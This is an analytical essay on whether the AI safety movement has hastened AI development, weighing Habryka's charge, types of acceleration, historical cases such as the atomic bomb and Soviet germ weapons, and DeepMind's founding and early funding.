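# Whether the AI safety movement has on net accelerated AI development

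## The charge against the AI safety movement and what it would take to prove it

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, writers, funders and organisations who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Most come from two overlapping communities: the rationalists, who gather around LessWrong, a web forum about sound reasoning, and the effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. For more than two decades, people in the movement have warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could lead to human extinction. In that time, the movement's ideas, money and people also helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that now train the most capable models. The charge is that the movement thereby brought the danger it set out to prevent closer.

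The best-known version of the charge comes from an insider, Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. From August 2021 Lightcone also ran an office in Berkeley, California, for people working on threats to humanity's survival, and some 500 to 600 people used it. In January 2023 Lightcone told them the office would close, and *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) later published the internal messages that explained why. Habryka wrote that the movement's ideas and communities had "played a pretty substantial role in the founding of the three leading AGI labs". He said he would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed, though he was "quite uncertain" about that, and he thought the movement had had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

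He was well placed to know, but he offered no calculation. He was telling the users of an office why he no longer wanted to pay for it, and the remark was part of a list of worries that began with the fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's big donors. An older message in the same collection, from October 2022, makes the stronger claim that people worried about AGI had been responsible for "a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI", and that talking about the danger had mostly made listeners more eager to race.

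Tyler Cowen, an economist much more optimistic about AI, quoted Habryka's remark in *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, an April 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, but gave it "a different valence". He accepted the history that Habryka regretted and saw as a reason to stop, but considered it a remarkable record of influence and offered his congratulations. He also called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists of all, for a separate reason. He argued that talk of existential risk gets the national security establishment involved in AI, and he did not expect it to handle AI as they would wish. Cowen brought no new evidence about how the labs began, so his agreement with Habryka on that point adds little to the case.

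### Who belongs to the movement

The movement's first organisation set out to build advanced AI itself. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, and until 2006 its stated purpose on its US tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Over the following years it turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key funders of the early movement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI risk to a much wider public.

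Effective altruism came later and brought a lot of money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest foundation associated with it, made AI safety a focus in 2016, and its grants the next year included $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that a single 11-person team there, which works to bring people into the field, spent over $150 million in 2025.

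The verdict depends partly on how the movement is defined, including when it began. *To make artificial intelligence safer use it more*, a 2024 column in The Irish Times, starts the story with effective altruism in the mid-2000s. That is too early for effective altruism, which was still nascent in 2013, and too late for the Singularity Institute. DeepMind, founded in 2010, is the first evidence for the charge if the movement includes the Singularity Institute's circle, but falls outside the charge if the movement means only effective altruism. The wider definition is fairer, because many of the same people and some of the same money went from that circle into the later movement. It still excludes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines whose purposes differ from ours, and I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, because neither left behind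 an organisation that could fund or staff a company.

It is also unclear whether the labs belong to the movement. *Timeline of AI safety* lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among the field's new organisations, which would make their products the movement's own work. Much depends on how the founder came to the movement's ideas. Someone who started a company because he was already worried about AI is a member, and the movement is responsible for the company's benefits as well as its harms. A convert was already building AI when he encountered the arguments, so the movement is responsible only for how he then changed course, and he may have become more careful. An opportunist would have built AI anyway, and talks about danger because it attracts recruits and makes the product sound powerful. The movement gave him that language and perhaps some staff.

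Public statements no longer help to tell these people apart, because nearly everyone at the top of the industry now makes the same ones. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes in the stakes. Private judgements of character are not much better. Habryka admitted that he could judge the moral character of Anthropic's leaders only marginally better than he had been able to judge that of FTX's. It is safer to rely on records from before a company existed, which show who introduced the founders, who put up the first money, and what the founders wrote about AI risk before they had anything to sell.

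The movement also has no single aim. The physicist Max Tegmark divides it into a camp that would race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "safely" and a camp that would not race at all. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes him, puts most of effective altruism's money and influence in the racing camp. Much of the charge is therefore one part of the movement accusing another.

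### Three meanings of "accelerated"

In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher who has argued for taking the idea of a slowdown seriously, lists several things that "slowing down" could mean, including slower progress overall and a shift of effort away from the riskiest work. "Speeding up" is just as vague and can refer to at least three different effects.

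Timeline acceleration means that a given level of AI capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would have. Habryka's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Safety researchers did much to develop RLHF, which helped turn language models into products. Habryka guessed that these products then attracted a great deal of investment. That investment may not have brought AGI much closer. Paul Christiano, one of RLHF's developers, estimated in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that ChatGPT's share of it sped up AGI by a matter of weeks.

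Race intensification means more competitors, or stronger pressure on each to move fast and take risks, regardless of when advanced AI arrives. The standard example is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Habryka wrote that unless one trusts Anthropic's leadership, all the movement achieves through the company is "adding another player to an AI arms race".

A change of leader means that a different organisation or country is ahead than would otherwise have been. In late 2022 the industry began to follow OpenAI, a seven-year-old lab founded partly out of worry about AI, although Google had long looked like the natural leader.

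These effects can occur separately. If twenty engineers leave a large lab to found a small one and continue the same work at the same speed, no capability arrives sooner. But the two companies now watch each other's releases, so the race is fiercer, and if the newcomer pulls ahead, the leader changes too. The split might even delay progress, since the labs would duplicate experiments and compete for the same chips, while each became less willing to hold back a risky model. Conversely, a lab with no serious rival could find a shortcut that makes capabilities arrive sooner without any race.

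Race intensification should be considered separately because it takes away the option of waiting. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development, yet no lab felt able to slow down alone. People who helped increase the number of labs would bear some responsibility for that situation even if they had not made AGI arrive any sooner.

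### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual is what would have happened without a given person, grant, paper or organisation. Timeline acceleration is how much later a capability would have arrived in that case. If a lab achieves a result in 2020, and a rival would otherwise have achieved it in 2021 or 2022 with equal probability, the expected speed-up is a year and a half. That figure applies only to that one result. If the next advance has to wait for better chips anyway, most of the gain disappears before anyone reaches AGI.

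The second date is a guess, and people make two opposite mistakes about it. One is to hold a single person responsible for everything that followed. If an investor meets a founder at a party, and the founder starts a lab that trains a famous model, the party's host is blamed for the model. But the investor, the founder and the first engineer were each just as necessary, and if each is given full responsibility, the total is several times the actual effect. Habryka saw a related problem in his own argument. People who think about AGI all day seem to be unusually good at building it, but the movement may attract clever people who are open to strange ideas, some of whom would have gone into AI anyway. He thought this explanation somewhat less likely but did not claim to have ruled it out.

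The other mistake is to excuse everything the movement did because somebody else would have done it. Somebody else usually would have eventually, and the dispute is about how much later. The excuse can also hold for each individual but fail for the group. If ten donors from the movement were each ready to fund a lab, no single donor made any difference, since another would have stepped in, but the ten together may have made the entire difference. Because the charge is against the movement, the right comparison is a world without the whole movement, where any replacement founders, funders and engineers have to come from outside it.

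Direct evidence on such questions is thin. In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed a few hundred people in or near the field, including some employees of AI labs, and 60% listed a programme funded by its capacity-building team among the four main influences on their careers. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses this survey to support the view that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment. A funder's survey about the value of its own grants is not a neutral source, and people can remember an influence without knowing what they would have done without it. Still, anyone who takes credit for redirecting careers into safety research will find it hard to argue that the recruits who ended up building AI would have done so anyway.

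The movement and the industry grew together, but that timing proves little by itself because causes ran in both directions. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the safety field's growth to the surge of interest that language models set off, and Cowen remarked that without AI progress there would be no real interest in safety.

In the comments under the Coefficient Giving grantmaker's post, a reader suggested that if the three labs count as results of the movement's recruiting and organising, that work has probably been strongly net negative. Even Habryka found this conclusion plausible but not obvious, because anyone who counts harms that broadly has to count benefits as broadly, including a long public record of taking the problem seriously before others did.

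### Faster is not the same as worse

So far the test covers only whether AI came sooner, with more competition, or under different leadership. Showing that this did harm requires a further premise. Habryka's was that humanity's chances of survival rise "a good amount with more time". *A note about differential technological development* gives one argument for this premise. It treats serial time as the scarce resource for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, because some steps can only begin when earlier ones are finished, however many people are available. If the necessary chain of steps takes 25 years and AGI is 26 years off, losing two years is fatal because AGI would arrive before the research was finished. The extra safety results that came with the speed-up may not make up for the lost time.

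Bostrom has recently argued for something close to the opposite. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. Without superintelligence they have on average about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching it lengthens expected life whenever

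(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. The 1,400 years do most of the work. Put 60 in their place and the same inequality tolerates a risk of only about 33%. When Bostrom lets the danger fall as safety research advances, some waiting becomes worthwhile, but usually no more than a few years, and for many settings the best course is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. He leaves future generations out of the calculation. As he notes, his own work of 2003 found that even very long delays can be best once they count.

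On Bostrom's assumptions, a movement that brought AGI forward by a year or two may have benefited people alive today. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this entirely. In *Full speed ahead* (2026), he calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper, and in another by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Others accept that the movement caused some acceleration but deny, for more conventional reasons, that it did net harm. In an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving concedes that the movement's efforts did real damage but judges, as a personal best guess, that the good has substantially outweighed it. They would all still disagree about the harm even if historians settled every date in the dispute.

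For each case, then, the questions are what happened, what would probably have happened otherwise, and which kind of acceleration, if any, resulted.

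## Earlier technologies hastened by fear of them: nuclear and biological weapons

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of people hastening a weapon because they feared it. Several of the physicists who first pressed the American government to act were refugees from Europe who feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

### A bomb to answer a German bomb

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Physicists in several countries soon saw that each split might release more neutrons, which would split more atoms, and that such a chain reaction might make a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, was among the most worried. In 1939 Germany stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had just seized, and according to the history site Not Even Past, Szilard thought this could only mean that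 Germany was developing a bomb. That July he visited Albert Einstein on Long Island, at first to ask for a letter to the Belgian queen mother, because the Belgian Congo was rich in uranium. Einstein eventually signed a letter to President Roosevelt urging "watchfulness and if necessary, quick action" (quoted in *Einstein's Pivotal Letter to FDR*, The Objective Standard).

Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which first met in October 1939. *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* (Blank, 2023) reports that the committee spent $6,000. Its slowness frustrated the émigrés. By early 1941 its members thought a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely any time soon.

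In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, made a calculation that would change officials' minds: a bomb needed only kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not the tons others had supposed. They warned that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, and argued that the best reply was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb" (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *Early Atomic Science*). The British government asked six physicists, the MAUD Committee, to check the argument. In July 1941 they reported that 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough and that the work would take about two to three years. Churchill decided to go ahead because of that report, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

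In August Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, travelled to the United States to find out why the Uranium Committee had stalled. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's closest scientific adviser, had been sceptical, and his colleague James Conant had wanted to shelve uranium work until after the war. By September Conant had changed his mind. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him: "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. In November an American committee confirmed the substance of those findings and estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million, a figure given in the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By late 1942 the effort had become the Manhattan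 Project.

Germany had nothing comparable. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the physicists were not serious. Holloway cites an estimate of about 1,000 people in the whole German project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent the Alsos mission into Europe to learn how far the Germans had got. In late 1944 its scientists found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project around then because its purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan, whose nuclear research had played no part in the decision to start the project.

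Fear of American research may also have spurred Germany's nuclear work. Heisenberg later attributed the Nazi government's interest in nuclear physics to news that the American military was funding atomic research. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* points out that there was no American funding for a bomb at the time, though the New York Times reported in April 1939 that a small amount of uranium might wreck New York.

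### How much Einstein's letter mattered

Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt probably did little to hasten the bomb. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Wellerstein (2014) doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, so something like the Uranium Committee might have existed anyway, and in any case that committee did not lead to the bomb. Wellerstein thinks that if matters had stayed as they were in early 1941, the United States would probably not have had a weapon ready by the summer of 1945. The push came from Britain's MAUD Committee, and the Department of Energy's history of the project gives a similar account, adding that the MAUD scientists had high credibility with Bush, Conant and Roosevelt.

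The letter is famous partly because the American government inserted it into many early copies of its official account of the project. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, and his name helped to justify the bomb. He later regretted his part. Silver, writing on the commentary site 19FortyFive, quotes him as saying that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. According to Wellerstein, Einstein blamed himself for more than he had caused.

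Fear of a German bomb may still have hastened the Allied one, because removing a whole movement from history can change more than removing one member. Without Einstein, the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time. But Frisch and Peierls, whose memorandum led to MAUD, feared Germany as Szilard did. Without any of the scientists who feared a German bomb, it is hard to see who would have persuaded two governments to pay for one in the middle of a war.

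At first, though, fear of Germany led the United States to spend only $6,000 on research. Until 1941, officials had no estimate from people they trusted that a bomb could be small enough, and built quickly enough, to matter in the war. A British report supplied that estimate. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the report was also a reminder that much of a leading Berlin institute had been working on uranium since the spring of 1940. If the case carries over to AI, the relevant warnings are those that came with evidence that the technology could be built.

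Scientists would soon have made the underlying discoveries anyway. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, wrote after the war that if the Germans had kept fission secret, the Americans would have found it within weeks. Fear sped up the industrial effort. Without it, that effort might have begun in peacetime, and nobody can now determine how fast it would have gone.

### Secrecy as a signal

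Szilard also campaigned for physicists to stop publishing on fission. This was useful because researchers at Columbia University withheld a measurement showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor, while German researchers, misled by their own measurement, gave up on graphite. But readers could see the gap in the journals. During the war, TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications and noted that The Physical Review, the main physics journal, was coming out once a month instead of twice.

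In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the military, looked for new research on fission and found none. According to the Linda Hall Library, he concluded that the Americans, the British and the Germans must all be working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin that April. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he warned that once the West had a bomb there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the work at home.

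Nobody knows whether Stalin read the letter. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, the letter probably would not have made a difference by itself, because Soviet intelligence already had information about German work and the MAUD report, the latter almost certainly from the spy John Cairncross. Even the stolen report had little effect at first. It reached Moscow in October 1941, as the German army approached the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942 but kept it small. In 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading with Beria for support, citing the "colossal development of this work abroad" in a letter that the Wilson Center has published in translation. In May 1945 the two men asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

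After the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, which carried out the first Soviet test in August 1949. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in one way or another, most of them in mining and construction. Flerov's deduction shows that an alert rival can read secrecy as a sign of progress. But it and every other warning were minor causes of the Soviet bomb compared with the demonstration at Hiroshima that such a weapon worked.

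### The Soviet germ weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons. But at the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a huge expansion of its own programme, built around new genetic engineering techniques. The programme came to employ about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*.

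One explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe the Americans had stopped, and American agencies had given them some reason for doubt. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a covert offensive programme was continuing. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls the deception "incomprehensibly foolish". The CIA and the National Security Council learned of it only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

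Whether the deception changed anything is disputed, and Leitenberg has given more than one answer. In 2012 he and Raymond Zilinskas published a long history of the Soviet programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their suggestion that the false stories "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax work. Two years later he told Congress that, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, he had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true if the false stories enlarged one part of a programme that Moscow would have expanded anyway. The Soviet records of the decision remain secret.

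The evidence for an internal motive is better. Soviet biology had fallen far behind under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had Stalin's backing. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, argues that biologists therefore "play[ed] the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, wrote an influential paper on the need to use the latest biotechnology for weapons. Fear of America played a role among scientists with lower clearance. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 of the programme's scientists, found that officials told those at the second level of secrecy that their research was purely a defence against an aggressive American programme. Scientists learned that the work was offensive only at the third level.

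The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, and Leitenberg notes that no other country had one then. Soviet disbelief that the United States had given up its biological weapons may have expanded the programme, but the case that fear hastened it is much weaker than for the atomic bomb. It is a better example of ambitious scientists using a foreign threat to get money and staff.

### The Zawahiri memo

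In late 2001 a Wall Street Journal reporter in Kabul bought two computers from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. One held a message about chemical and biological weapons, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. He wrote that, despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly saying how easily they could be made from available materials. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington.

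This is the most direct evidence in any of these cases, because a hostile reader of the warnings names them as the source of his interest. But he was trying to persuade a colleague, and other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda's interest had other sources. George Tenet, who then headed the CIA, dated it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway. Bin Laden declared in 1998, before the message, that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and Harmouch (2026) attributes al-Qaeda's programmes to a long-standing ambition. The warnings may have drawn a group that already wanted such weapons towards biological ones in particular.

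The warnings did not give al-Qaeda the means to make the weapons. Zawahiri and Atif began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist they recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor started work in Kandahar but had to abandon his laboratory when American forces arrived in late 2001. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, calls the wider subject "a history of hype". Officials who exaggerated how easy the weapons were to make may have misled al-Qaeda as well as the public.

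### Fear that slowed a technology

Nixon's 1969 decision is an example of fear leading to restraint. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had campaigned against germ weapons for years, and Cross (2021) describes how Henry Kissinger, a former colleague who now advised Nixon, carried Meselson's reports to the president. Meselson argued that because the United States already had nuclear weapons, developing a cheap weapon of mass killing would mainly show poorer countries how to get one.

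Biologists also restrained themselves. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The pause had lasted less than a year. The US government relaxed the rules that followed the meeting after the feared accidents did not happen. Asilomar delayed some experiments slightly, but it may have sped up the field as a whole by heading off stricter laws.

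Human reproductive cloning has stayed blocked for much longer. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many governments then banned the cloning of babies. Nobody has credibly claimed to have produced a cloned baby. This is only partly due to fear, since cloning also fails often, endangers mother and child, and offers most parents nothing they want.

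With nuclear power, the public feared accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 hardened opposition in many countries. Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum, and Germany shut its last three in 2023. Costs also hurt the industry. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, as construction became more expensive and electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected.

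### What separates the two groups

| Case | Did people think a rival was ahead or close? | Did they expect a decisive advantage? | Could the worried people build it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and British atomic bomb | Yes, Germany | Yes | Yes, with state money | Faster |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Yes, the United States | Yes, above all after Hiroshima | Yes, with state money | Faster |
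| Soviet germ weapons after 1971 | Disputed | A cheap surprise weapon | Yes | Expanded |
| Al-Qaeda's anthrax | No race, but the enemy knew of the weapon | Yes | No | Tried and failed |
| American germ weapons | Not decisive for Nixon | No, given nuclear weapons | Yes | Ended |
| Recombinant DNA | Only scientific competitors | No | Yes | Brief pause |
| Human cloning | A few maverick doctors | No | Mostly not | Blocked |
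| Nuclear power | No | No | Mostly not | Slower in some countries |

The atomic physicists and Berg's group were both able to build the technology, but holding back was a greater risk for the physicists. Szilard thought it could mean losing a war, whereas Berg might have fallen a few months behind another laboratory. Berg and his colleagues could make their pause work because they and their readers were the people doing the experiments.

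Two comparisons are especially useful because each involves the same science put to different uses. Governments raced to build fission bombs, but several gave up fission as a source of electricity. Biologists in the West paused genetic engineering in 1974, within three years of the Soviet decision to build weapons with it. In both cases, the technology moved faster where governments wanted it as a weapon. Having a rival was not enough, since Nixon gave up germ weapons during the Cold War. Acceleration seems to require both a rival and an advantage that looks decisive. Warnings about AGI often describe both, which is why they can lead to calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

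That hypothesis is drawn from eight cases, which are not a fair sample. People remember the atomic bomb because it worked. Warnings that changed nothing leave little trace, as do weapons that were never built because someone feared them early enough. The cases are also not independent, since Stalin's crash programme responded to the American bomb. Weapons development also tends to involve rivals and hopes of a decisive advantage, so we cannot use these eight cases to separate the effect of fear from the effect of military demand. They show that frightened people can hasten what they fear, as Frisch and Peierls very probably did, but not how often that happens.

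## DeepMind: founders and first investors who met through AI risk circles

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London company, in 2010. It started with about £2 million, most of it from an investor whom Hassabis met through the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. DeepMind is the oldest of the three labs in Habryka's accusation.

The fullest history of DeepMind is *The Infinity Machine* (2026) by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. It relies on the memory of Hassabis, who talked with Mallaby for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis refused to be interviewed for Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for 1843 magazine, and most of its 25 sources spoke anonymously, so readers cannot check their motives.

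### Two routes to the same company

Legg, a New Zealander, was interested in AGI well before LessWrong opened in 2009. In the early 2000s he suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who made it popular. He had come across worries about superintelligence in the work of Yudkowsky and of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who expects machines to overtake people this century. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), built on a definition of intelligence that he had worked out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. They scored an agent π by

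Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K in every case. But the formula gives "general" a definite meaning: an agent is intelligent if it does well at many different tasks. DeepMind's first well-known result, in December 2013, fitted that idea. It was a single learning method that the company applied unchanged to seven Atari video games.

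Legg's thesis won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to *Can we achieve AGI by 2028?*, a newsletter's summary of an interview with him. So the movement was encouraging him before DeepMind existed, though the prize came after the work and can't explain why he did it. He then spent months on LessWrong, reading Yudkowsky's arguments and commenting. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former DeepMind researcher, says that Legg gave talks warning about AGI before he founded the company, so he was clearly worried before he had a commercial interest in AI. In 2011, a year after the founding, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, and that December he put the most likely date for human-level AGI at 2025.

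Hassabis came to AI through games and neuroscience. He was a chess prodigy who wrote a bestselling video game as a teenager, and in 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. Charles Matthews, who knew him at Cambridge, told Hodson that at 20 Hassabis already had a plan for what he needed to learn before going into AI. He ran a games studio until 2005, which Matthews thinks was only to gain management experience. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London to learn how the brain handles concepts and memory. He met Legg at the university, where Legg had a research post. Suleyman was a friend from Hassabis's youth.

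Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", as quoted in a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*. But Hassabis shared one of its assumptions, that AGI would be safest if a single project built it, and he imagined gathering an elite team of scientists at a secluded site. Legg is therefore the only one of the three founders who can confidently be counted as part of the movement, and he did not end up in charge. By 2018, according to *What just happened?*, Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had by then set up two teams that took AGI more seriously than most of the company did. One worked on safety. The other was secretive and worked on building AGI itself, and friends of the essay's author called it the "danger team".

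### The money from Thiel

The Singularity Institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which Peter Thiel helped fund. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk there on what neuroscience could contribute to building AGI. Hodson calls the lecture an alibi, saying Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Thiel. According to another *Book Review* of Mallaby, on the blog Millicosm, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

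Both versions may be true. Hassabis had planned the encounter for a year, and he told an interviewer that he used chess as his "unique hook" because he knew Thiel loved the game. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider. That matches Hodson's figure of £1.4 million, or 70% of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Hassabis would probably have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's help, but the Summit where he found him would not have existed without the Institute.

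Thiel invested for reasons other than fear of AI. At the 2009 Summit he had said his biggest worry about the Singularity, the point at which machines begin to improve themselves rapidly, was that it would take too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to escape economic decline, and he liked bets that other investors avoided. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Mallaby, credits the deal to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, who championed it when most people considered AI a dead end. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream.

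Thiel was one of the movement's main donors, but his motives complicate the charge that it accelerated AI. The Summit attracted people who wanted superintelligence as well as people who feared it, with talks on subjects such as defeating ageing, and DeepMind got its first money from the enthusiasts. The movement contributed by bringing together nearly everyone who took AGI seriously.

### Tallinn's stake

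Jaan Tallinn, who had made his fortune from Skype, invested in DeepMind because he was afraid of AI. In March 2009 he spent four hours at a restaurant in San Francisco's airport looking for holes in Yudkowsky's arguments and found none. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled that he began talking with Hassabis after approaching him at a conference. He wanted a large enough stake to have a voice in the company but did not want to speed it up directly. He later joined the board.

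Jaan Tallinn gave a second reason for investing in AI companies in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023): "I want to displace money that doesn't care". If other investors were ready to fill a DeepMind round anyway, his money replaced theirs and didn't speed up the research. Otherwise, it paid for research that would have had to wait.

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, calls Tallinn "a critical early investor" and says DeepMind "relied on the Rationalists for its early funding". But by Tallinn's own account, his fund missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Elon Musk had also invested by the time of the sale. A 1% stake could hardly have been critical to DeepMind's survival, though Tallinn's board seat gave him more access than his money alone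 would have. He later judged the whole strategy a failure.

### Whether DeepMind counts

Effective altruists sometimes object that their movement can't be responsible for DeepMind, because the name "effective altruism" came into use only in 2011. Critics reply that the same people credit the movement with GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, and that credit and blame should follow the same rule. This is a good reply, and Tallinn's career supports it. He gave money to the Singularity Institute and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, one of the later movement's best-known organisations. Someone who joined effective altruism in 2015 to buy mosquito nets isn't responsible for DeepMind, but the objection doesn't clear the AI safety movement as a whole.

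### The sale to Google and the ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson puts the price at $600 million and the early investors' return at 5,000%. Other published prices range from $400 million to $650 million. Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because he did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company, and may have prompted Google's interest by bragging to its co-founder Larry Page about his investment in DeepMind.

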